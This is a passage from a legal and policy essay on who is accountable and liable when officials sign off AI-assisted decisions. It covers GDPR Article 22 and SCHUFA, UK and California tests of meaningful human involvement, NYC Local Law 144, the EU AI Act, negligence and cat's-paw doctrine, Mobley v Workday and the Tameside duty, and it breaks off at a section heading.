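Part of the answer is that a human adviser is responsible too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci borrow the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of public accountability, under which someone must explain her conduct to a forum that can question her, judge her and impose consequences. A clerk who leaves the damp out of a summary can face all of this. Her manager can ask why she did it, and the risk to her reputation and job gives her a reason to be careful in the first place. The officer can ask an AI tool the same question and will probably get a fluent reply, but that reply is newly generated text and may not describe what caused the omission. Sanctioning the tool would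 be meaningless. The people who built and chose it can be questioned and sanctioned, but they probably never saw this file.

Still, human advisers were never a complete safeguard. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the court's findings. The US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but held that the findings are still the court's own. Even before AI, then, a judge's written reasons could be poor evidence of how the judge had thought. Unlike the father, though, the losing side in that case knew who had written the draft and had a chance to respond to it.

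Large organisations also spread decisions over so many people that no one seems to be to blame. Philosophers called this the problem of many hands long before they worried about learning machines. Walton accepts that plenty of institutions failed the authorship test before AI, but argues that AI lets them fail it with less effort and makes the failure harder to see. That is plausible, especially where every officer uses the same tool.

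A tool is easier to investigate than a clerk. An investigator can run it again on the father's file, then add a sentence about the damp to the summary and see whether the tool still recommends refusal. The same test wouldn't work on a clerk, who will remember the first attempt and may have guessed what the investigator wants to hear. But rerunning the tool only explains the tool's behavior. For the father to get an answer from a person, the council has to make someone responsible for the summaries, as the clerk once was.

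## Checking which laws still apply once a person has signed

Many of the laws that could force the council to tell the father about its tool apply only to automated decisions. They require a notice, an explanation, a way to contest the result or an independent audit. But they usually limit their scope with a phrase such as "solely automated", so a person's signature can exempt a decision. If the tool had refused the father by itself, the council would have owed him more than it does now that an officer has signed, even if the tool influenced both refusals equally.

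Lawmakers had a reasonable motive for this design. They wanted to stop machines from deciding people's cases with nobody to hear an appeal, and an officer who really decides a case already provides much of that protection. But it is hard to define how much human involvement is enough, and the laws define it differently.

### The questions to ask

To find out which laws apply to a signed decision, an investigator can ask six questions in this order:

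1. Did the system evaluate the person, or did it only apply a rule that somebody had already set?
2. Does the outcome affect the person's legal rights, or something about as important?
3. Did the reviewer's involvement meet the law's own test?
4. Even if it did, had an earlier score already settled the result?
5. If the decision counts as automated, does the law allow it, and with what safeguards?
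6. Which duties apply whoever decided?

The first two questions are easy to answer in the housing case. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. Software that then rejects a card is applying a human decision. By that reasoning, even Cigna's PxDx might not count as making decisions, because people at Cigna wrote its list in advance. The housing tool does much more than apply a list, because it turns 64 pages of evidence into a judgment of need. The guidance also names the refusal of housing support as an example of a decision with a legal effect. So the father's rights depend mostly on what the officer did.

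### Article 22 and the score behind the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This includes profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health or finances. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they don't invoke it. An organisation can take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

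Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a signature takes a decision outside the rule on "solely" automated decisions only if the human involvement is meaningful and more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. *Humans in the lead* (2026), advice to London councils from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), cites these guidelines. If "solely" were read literally, any signature would be enough to avoid the rule. One of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, does refer to decisions "without any human intervention", but *Humans in the lead* notes that recitals are only indicative.

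The SCHUFA case began when a bank refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent the bank negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her. It told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

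The Court of Justice rejected that defence. It held that a "decision" can include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically, and the score significantly affected her because, as the German court had found, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The score was therefore itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee's later signature on the refusal made no difference, because the automated decision had already happened.

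The Court also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

If the council were in Ireland, where the GDPR applies directly, the father could argue that his 46 points were a decision in their own right. The worry about a gap is weaker in his case, because he has only one organisation to ask. But the Court's main argument was about the effect of the score, and that argument applies equally within a single organisation.

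The required strength of the influence is harder to determine, because the ruling gives no percentage. In the invented trial, officers refused 84% of the applications that the tool recommended refusing when they saw its advice, and 54% when they didn't. A court might or might not call 84% "almost all". The Court's reference to the score's "determining role" suggests that the 30-point difference matters instead. Yet the Court relied on a finding about how often a low score led to refusal, which didn't cover how many of those borrowers the bank would have turned down regardless. A council that withholds its tool's advice at random would have better evidence on this point than the Court had.

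Under the ruling, a company that scores people and sells the scores, as SCHUFA does, can itself take the automated decision, so the usual advice about suppliers doesn't always apply. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Article 22 duty falls on whichever organisation decides about the person, so a deployer can't pass it to a supplier by contract. That is right for a provider that only runs software on the council's instructions.

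### Uber's reviewers

The SCHUFA ruling applies to a score produced before the human review. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the review itself. Four Uber drivers had lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. In 2021, a lower court had accepted Uber's account that two members of its risk team had to agree before it deactivated a driver. The appeal court found the human review largely symbolic for three of the four. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that nobody had heard the drivers' side, and that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

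The ruling matters for sign-off because it put the burden of proof on the company. The drivers didn't have to prove that the reviewers were careless, which they could hardly have done without seeing Uber's records. Under the same rule, the officer's user name would not be enough proof in the housing case. The council would have to show what she could see and whether she could change the result, and a screen that left out temporary priority would count against it. Much of the proof would come from the earlier tests of time, evidence, competence and authority.

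In a more recent case, in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French regulator that had received the drivers' complaint. The case is less useful as a guide to signatures because the authority didn't have to decide how much review is enough. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine and that Uber will appeal. Uber says people are involved in these decisions today, so the question the Amsterdam court faced may well come up again.

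### Whether Article 22 has changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. As of early December 2026, the EU has not yet amended the article. At present, if an organisation claims that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, others can object that a human could have made the decision just as well. Under the proposal, Turki explains, that objection would no longer be enough to defeat the claim. Uber could then argue that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with drivers, even though its staff could have done the checking.

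EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would weaken a prohibition that has limited exceptions. The EU's data protection bodies also want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. National governments may be sympathetic, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure.

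The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had settled its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* notes that talks between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its position. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations after a dispute inside its largest political group. An investigator should therefore apply the existing article, as interpreted in SCHUFA, and check whether it has changed before relying on it for a later decision.

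### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and its version still has the title *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). But the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. They have four parts:

- Article 22A says that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.
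- Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. It also bars any that rely on a legal basis called recognised legitimate interests.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets a government minister specify, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

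For automated decisions that use no sensitive data, the UK has largely replaced a ban that had exceptions with a permission that requires safeguards. Whether the person affected gets those safeguards now depends on how the law defines human involvement, and a minister could change that definition without a new Act.

The ICO's draft guidance says that the reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand how the system works and where it fails, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The reviewer should do this for every person, so spot checks aren't enough. If 200 cases out of 10,000 were audited, the other 9,800 still wouldn't count as human decisions. Having a human design the system doesn't make its decisions human either. The guidance also says that the organisation should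 record how the human was involved.

An officer who glances at the score and signs after eight seconds fails this test. The refusal relied partly on a child's asthma, which is health data, so Article 22B applies. Without explicit consent covering all the personal data behind the decision, the council must show that the decision was necessary for a contract, or that the law required or authorised it. In either case it must also satisfy the GDPR's condition of substantial public interest. Housing law might well provide the authority, but a council that believed its officers were deciding would probably never have checked. Such a signature can therefore mean that the council had no right to decide this way, and that it owed the father safeguards it didn't provide.

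The framed judgment is harder to decide. The council could argue that the officer had authority and considered the factors the tool had based its recommendation on. The father could reply that someone who sees only what the tool selected has no real control over the result. Under the EU guidelines, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, which favours him more clearly. SCHUFA might help him too, but the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU's legal system, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

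If the officer read the whole file and then adopted the tool's argument about the repairs team, her involvement was meaningful under almost any interpretation of the law. The refusal would legally be hers, even though the tool had changed the result.

### California's three conditions

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which took effect on 1 January 2026, contain a more precise test. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then notify people before using it, tell them on request how it was used on them, and in many cases let them opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

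The regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

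These rules cover housing decisions, among others, but apply only to larger for-profit businesses, so a council would be exempt. The table shows the same hypothetical refusal under each system, with a private landlord in place of the council in California.

| What the officer did | EU Article 22 | UK Article 22A | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed after eight seconds | Solely automated | Solely automated | No human involvement |
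| Read the summary but never opened the file | Probably solely automated | Arguable | No human involvement, since the health visitor's letter was relevant |
| Read the whole file and adopted the tool's reason | Human decision, unless the score counts as a decision under SCHUFA | Human decision | Human involvement |

California's test is the clearest of the three on framed judgment because it requires a review of other relevant information. The father's advantage there is limited, though, because the business decides for itself whether its reviewers meet the conditions. If it concludes that they do, it sends no notice, and the applicant has no reason to suspect that anyone used the technology.

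### New York City's missing audits

Employers in New York City decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies to them. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software.

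The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors has no duties under the law. The recruiters may sincerely describe their work that way even if the score determines the outcome in most cases, much as the analysts in the Anthropic trial rarely mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

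In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates, or 4.6% and 3.3% of the employers. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used the tools the law covers, and others could have concluded that it didn't apply to them because their recruiters were involved. The researchers chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit or notice is lawful.

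The New York State Comptroller's audit of the law's enforcement, published in December 2025, is more direct evidence of a problem. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had also received only two complaints about these tools in two years, and 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

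Poor enforcement also explains some of this, and it and the trigger reinforce each other. The city relied heavily on complaints, and a candidate is unlikely to complain about a tool that the employer has decided it doesn't have to disclose.

### Duties that survive the signature

When a signature does take a decision outside these rules, many other legal duties still apply. The ICO's *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?*, older guidance now under review, states that organisations must still record a lawful basis for using the data and follow the data protection principles, which require fairness and accuracy. The father might do better to argue unfairness than inaccuracy, because the information that his younger child has asthma and takes medication is accurate, if incomplete.

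In England, section 166A of the Housing Act 1996 also lets him ask the council which decisions about the facts of his case it took into account and request a review of them, whether a person or a machine made them. The public-law duty to make reasonable inquiries, known as the Tameside duty, also applies to human decisions. He could make a freedom of information request too, though these usually reveal more about a tool than about a particular refusal. *Decision making machines?* (Lewin and Clapp, 2026) cites *Hurfurt v ICO, DWP*, a 2026 tribunal case involving the UK's welfare department, as an example of a strong public interest in disclosure even though the decision was not fully automated.

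None of these laws specifically requires the council to tell him that an AI system was involved. The EU AI Act does, because its main duties depend on what a system is for. It classes a system as high-risk if the provider intends public authorities to use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, which include housing assistance according to its recitals. In Ireland, the housing tool would therefore normally be high-risk before any officer used it.

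| Article | Duty | Why it survives sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider builds the system so that it logs events automatically | It concerns the design of the system |
| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against over-reliance and override it | It assumes that a person is involved |
| 26 | The deployer assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keeps logs for at least six months, and tells people that it is using the system on them | The notice also covers systems that only assist in making decisions |
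| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision to an adversely affected person who asks | It covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output", with no requirement that they be solely automated |

This Act requires the officer's signature, and signing doesn't exempt the decision from the Act. Its duties don't guarantee a real review, since a trained officer with full authority can still sign after eight seconds. But the father would at least learn that the tool existed and could ask what part it had played.

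Sign-off can still lead to an exemption in another way. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies in four situations, one of which is that the system only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies and must document that judgment. It could say that its tool only prepares the file and the officer makes the assessment.

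That argument should fail for the housing tool as a whole, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and scoring a family's medical need is very likely profiling. If the provider sold the summariser as a separate product without a score, it would look much more like preparation, even though the summary left out the damp. The Act's wording would then allow two readings. The father could argue that the summary materially influences the outcome because it determines what the officer knows. The provider could answer that the Act lists preparatory tasks as a situation where the exemption applies, so nobody needs to measure the influence separately.

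For now the Act would not help him. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including public benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so he probably couldn't rely on it before December 2027 either. This amendment is separate from the stalled proposal to change the GDPR, though both are called the Digital Omnibus.

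Article 14 of the Act lists what a human overseer must be able to do, and the Act provides for fines. McClune (2026) therefore goes a little far in *AI's human in the loop means you* by complaining that nobody says how to carry out or enforce the oversight requirement, or who the overseer should be. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, no rate at which reviewers must catch errors, and no test for telling an attentive overseer from an inattentive one.

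### How wide the trigger should be

A law with a wide trigger can burden people who use tools that hardly matter. A spreadsheet that sorts applications by date influences which ones an officer reads before she gets tired, and a search box influences which policy she finds. If every such tool needed an audit and a notice, the council would spend money that could go on housing, and applicants would soon ignore the notices. California's regulator faced this objection over an earlier draft of its regulations, which would have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. It dropped that wording in 2025 after businesses complained about the scope and cost.

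A narrow trigger can also make an empty signature the cheapest option. Suppose, using invented figures, that a council makes 10,000 decisions a year and an officer costs it £20 an hour. Eight-second signatures would cost about £440 in total, and twenty-minute reviews about £66,700. If either would take the decisions outside the law, the council saves roughly £66,000 by choosing the signatures. A possible penalty of £1 million would outweigh that saving only if the chance of incurring it were above about 6.6% a year. Where enforcement is as weak as the Comptroller found it in New York, an organisation could reasonably expect to escape the penalty.

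In principle, a test of meaningful involvement corrects this incentive because only a real review earns the exemption. It may also give organisations a reason to pay for proper review. But this depends on regulators being able to tell a real review from a nominal one, and the Amsterdam case took the drivers years and an appeal. Placing the burden of proof on the deployer, as that court did, helps more than adding another qualifier to the word "involvement".

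The wide and narrow positions are easier to reconcile if each duty has its own trigger. The right to human intervention makes sense only when no human has properly considered the case, so it can reasonably depend on whether the decision was automated. An officer who reads the whole file gives the father a human decision, but unless someone tells him, he still won't know that an AI system wrote the reasons or supplied the argument that changed her mind. The duties to give notice and an explanation should therefore depend on whether the system influenced the decision, and Articles 26 and 86 of the AI Act come close to this.

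The main objection is that influence is expensive to measure, and a small council can't run a trial for every tool. The AI Act lists the areas where a decision matters most and presumes that systems used there are influential, with exemptions for minor ones. The presumption will sometimes cover a trivial tool, which is tolerable if the duty is easy to meet. The council could easily add a sentence to the father's letter saying that an AI system had summarised his file, recommended refusal and drafted the reasons. He could then ask to see the summary and notice that it didn't mention the damp.

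## Deciding who is legally liable

Suppose the council sends the father that summary, and he notices that the damp is missing and takes it to a lawyer. He may have good moral grounds for blaming the officer, the manager who set her workload and the engineers who designed the summaries. A court asks narrower questions, roughly in this order: who owed him a duty, whether a breach of that duty caused his harm, whether the officer's signature broke the causal link between the harm and the manager and engineers, and what he can prove.

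### Who owed a duty

In England, any claim for money would probably fail at the first question. In *O'Rourke v Camden* (1997), the House of Lords held that a homeless man could not sue a council for damages for failing to house him, because Parliament had created the duty as part of a welfare scheme for the general public. His remedy was judicial review, in which a court can quash an unlawful decision and make the council decide again. A court would very likely treat a refusal of priority the same way. The father is unlikely to get damages from the provider either, because English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss caused by a company the claimant had no dealings with.

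A patient with a physical injury has a stronger claim. In another invented case, a hospital's AI tool drafts a prescription for ten times the right dose, a doctor signs it, and the drug permanently damages the patient's hearing. The doctor and the hospital owe the patient a duty of care. The tool's provider probably does too, because anyone could foresee that a wrong dose would hurt someone.

Employers are vicariously liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the hospital has to pay this patient whether the fault lay in the doctor's checking before sign-off or in the hospital's own choice of tool. The origin of the error matters more when the hospital and the provider dispute how much each should pay. If the patient's losses are £100,000 and a judge finds the provider 30% responsible, the patient can recover the full sum from the hospital, which can then claim £30,000 from the provider.

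### Whether the signature breaks the chain

A claimant must usually show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach. The father's 27% minimum from the invented trial would not meet that standard. The patient could prove this more easily, because few doctors would write a tenfold dose unprompted.

The provider can still argue that the doctor's signature was an intervening cause, a later act that shifts legal responsibility for the harm to the person who did it. Courts mainly ask whether the later act was foreseeable and how free and informed it was. Deliberate sabotage by a stranger usually relieves the earlier party of liability, but when someone carelessly fails to notice another's mistake, both are usually liable.

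By that test, an empty approval should seldom protect the provider, because rubber-stamping is foreseeable. A framed judgment should seldom protect it either. If the tool had misreported the patient's weight and the doctor had carefully checked the dose against the wrong figure, her decision would have been free but uninformed. The provider has its best case when the doctor saw that the dose was ten times the usual one, read the tool's argument for it and agreed. The law largely matches the moral analysis of adopted reasons, and it gives providers a strong incentive to say that the doctor knew what she was signing.

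An older version of this argument comes from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer that founded modern negligence law in Britain. Lord Atkin held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care when its goods reach them with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". Sign-off resembles such an examination, but the test is whether the maker could reasonably expect a check that would find the defect. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936), the makers of woollen underwear that gave a man dermatitis were liable even though he could have washed it first, because they had no reason to expect that he would. Similarly, a provider that advertises its summaries as a way to avoid reading the file has little reason to expect the officer to find a letter on page 47.

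American drug law protects makers more firmly through the learned-intermediary rule, which lets a drug company meet its duty to warn about a medicine by warning the prescribing doctor rather than the patient. If the warning was adequate, the patient's failure-to-warn claim against the company fails. If it was inadequate, most courts still require the patient to prove that a proper warning would have changed the doctor's decision. California's Supreme Court relaxed this requirement in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024). A patient there can also win by showing that the doctor would have given the stronger warning to the patient and that a sensible patient would then have refused the treatment.

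An AI provider could argue that it likewise warned the doctor to check every output. The analogy is partly sound, because the doctor knows the patient and the provider doesn't. But the rule depends on the warning giving the intermediary useful information. A drug label lists particular side effects and often how common they are, while "verify all outputs" doesn't help a doctor identify which outputs tend to be wrong. The rule also mainly covers warnings, so it gives a provider much less protection against a claim that the tool was badly designed.

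### Influence through an innocent decision-maker

Intervening cause and the learned-intermediary rule can both stop liability at the person who signs. In American employment law, "cat's paw" liability has the opposite effect. It makes an employer liable when a biased employee gets an unbiased manager to do the harm. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts from a fire.

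The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. As SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap* describes, he said that his supervisors had invented special work rules for him as part of a campaign to get rid of him, then falsely reported that he had broken them. A more senior manager with no such bias investigated and fired him. According to Employer Law Report's *Supreme Court upholds cat's paw liability* (2011), a jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the manager had relied on more than the supervisors' advice. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that an employer is liable if:

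1. a supervisor acts out of bias against the military;
2. the supervisor intends the act to cause a dismissal or another adverse employment action; and
3. the act is a proximate cause of that action, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.

The manager's own investigation did not automatically clear the hospital. Troutman's *After "Cat's Paw" Case, Employers May Still Land On Their Feet* notes that Justice Alito wanted a rule under which it would have, but the majority refused. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *The Supreme Court Adopts a Proximate Cause Test for Cat's Paw Discrimination* explains that a biased report can remain a cause if the investigator considers it without finding that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it.

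That test is close to the right one for sign-off, because it depends on whether the decision would stand without the tainted advice, not just on whether someone reviewed it. A housing officer who read only the summary could not pass it, however long she spent reading.

The intent element is hard to apply to AI. Suppose Staub's hospital had used a scoring tool that learned from past dismissals to mark people down for absences, including those for army training, and a manager had fired him after seeing his score. The score may be a proximate cause, but the tool has no bias against the army in the sense the Court meant, and no intention of getting anybody fired. Staub would have to find a person with that intention, such as an executive who chose the absence measure to get rid of reservists. If everyone involved had only been careless, the doctrine would not help him.

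A disparate-impact claim avoids this problem because it challenges a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever anyone intended. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) cites *Staub* to support the view that a biased input remains actionable when a human ratifies it. This applies *Staub*'s reasoning about causation without its requirement of intent. That is fair for disparate-impact claims, but it wouldn't turn an unbiased manager's use of a skewed score into intentional discrimination. Chang's main support for the disparate-impact claims is *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), where the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory step in a selection process is unlawful even if the overall result is balanced.

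### Workday and the agency theory

*Staub* makes the employer liable for its own supervisors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, is suing the software company Workday rather than an employer. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and got none of them. One rejection allegedly arrived at 12:55 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

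In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of employers. Federal anti-discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. The complaint alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than simply applying the employers' criteria by rote.

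At the hearing, Judge Lin had asked about a supplier that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Judge Lin wrote that without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for it. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap, even though the supplier in the example is clearly at fault. Judge Lin closed the gap by interpreting the word "agent", which was already in the statute.

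Under this theory, an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over forty doesn't make the spreadsheet's maker its agent. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the court applied this limit in May 2025, when it let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective but left out applicants whom an employer screened only on criteria it had chosen itself. By analogy, it would matter whether the council picked the 50-point threshold or the provider's model produced the 46 points.

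Sign-off makes it harder to decide whether the supplier is an agent, because some of the disputed features only give recruiters a recommendation. Chang argues that if recruiters are free to reject a recommendation but almost never do, it has the same weight as an automatic rejection, so the supplier is an agent. This argument is reasonable for starting a case, when an applicant has little evidence beyond a few visible patterns. It is weaker as proof at trial, because a low override rate doesn't show that the recommendation changed anyone's decision.

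By December 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June a judge let claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters there. On 10 November, Workday asked the court not to certify a wider class and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday described itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

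Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court could only decide job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. The second argument is weaker than it sounds because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected everywhere, so their experiences will look alike whether or not the tools had any effect. A useful test would compare rejection rates with the features on and off across all applicants, including those who got interviews.

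The applicants would struggle to make that comparison themselves, because Workday has the algorithm and hundreds of separate employers have the results. Strydom reports that in May 2026 the applicants asked for the employers' applicant data and the court refused, because they had not shown that Workday controlled it. In July the court found that Workday didn't possess the data either, since it sits in password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing. The court also held that the applicants can't see Workday's bias tests of one feature, which are privileged because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice.

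Under the agency theory, employers remain liable for their own hiring practices. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 an employer in Connecticut can't cite its use of automated technology as a defense to a discrimination claim.

### A public body's duty to inquire

The father can't get damages, but in judicial review he may not need to prove that the tool caused the refusal. He can instead challenge how the council informed itself. Its duty to inform itself comes from *Tameside* (1976), a dispute over grammar schools. There, a newly elected council had dropped a plan to abolish selection, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead. He doubted that it could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had never established whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock asked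 whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty extends to the AI system itself. When a tool materially influences a decision, an authority should inquire into whether the tool is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How far it must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool. The duty would therefore apply to sign-off even when a person was really involved in the decision, a situation the special rules on automated decisions don't cover.

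The father has a strong argument on the facts. The council already held the health visitor's letter, and the medical test depended on what it said. An officer who never opened the file skipped the most obvious step available to her. On the second inquiry, he would ask what testing the council had done before it let officers rely on the summaries. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) similarly finds no adequate assessment of how the Home Office's tools affect the quality of decisions.

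Courts don't enforce this duty strictly. Huq explains that the authority itself chooses what to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries. A court won't intervene just because more inquiry would have been sensible. Judges applied that standard in 2014 when they rejected a claim that the government should have consulted more widely on where to rebury Richard III.

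Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* Huq cites, doubts that this standard is adequate for AI. He suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing test can already handle such cases, because once an official relies substantially on a tool, information about its reliability becomes central to a rational decision. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) offers some support for this flexibility. It discusses a recent case suggesting that the duty is more demanding for some decisions to detain migrants.

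Huq's reading is attractive because a court could adopt it without changing the law. Its weakness is that the court must compare the council's conduct with what a reasonable authority would do. If most councils buy such tools based on a demonstration and a short pilot, a judge will find it hard to say that no reasonable council would have relied on those alone. Craig's approach would let the judge ask directly whether the testing was good enough, but judges would have to assess technical evidence they may not understand well. The difference matters to the father only if the officer read the whole file. If she didn't, he can probably win under either test.

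The council's remaining defence is that, under the Senior Courts Act 1981, a court must normally refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different. In the invented trial, officers who saw no advice refused 54% of the applications that the tool recommended refusing. This would help the applicant, because 54% is well below "highly likely". Even if he won, he would only get a fresh decision, and a second officer who reads about the damp may also refuse him.

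### Questioning the official

In the United States, the Morgan rule usually prevents litigants from asking an official whether she relied on the tool. The rule comes from a dispute over the fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the Secretary of Agriculture had to consider the evidence himself, though subordinates could sift and analyse it for him. The agents later questioned the Secretary in court about how much of the record he had read. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court said that he should never have been questioned about this, because courts shouldn't probe an official's mental processes any more than they would a judge's.

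Together, these rulings require an official to consider the evidence but make it very hard to find out whether she did. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allows a challenger to question the official if the agency made no formal findings at the time. If it did make findings, the challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. AI makes written findings easy to produce, so an agency can have a full set for every case, and laundering often involves no bad faith for a challenger to show.

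The rule is sensible because officials who had to testify about every decision would have little time to make them, and staff might advise them less frankly if they expected a court to read their advice. But a risk score, a generated summary and a log of which documents someone opened are not mental processes, and court review won't make a tool's drafts less candid. A challenger could reasonably ask for these as part of the material the agency considered, without questioning anyone. Agencies will probably reply that an AI draft is like a staff memo, which they can often withhold, and courts have not settled the point.

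England has no equally firm rule, and public authorities owe the court a duty of candour in judicial review, but claimants can still find it hard to challenge an official account. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) observes that a claimant will find it virtually impossible to disprove a government body's claim that human oversight was meaningful, because the body holds nearly all the information.

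### Statutes that change what the claimant must prove

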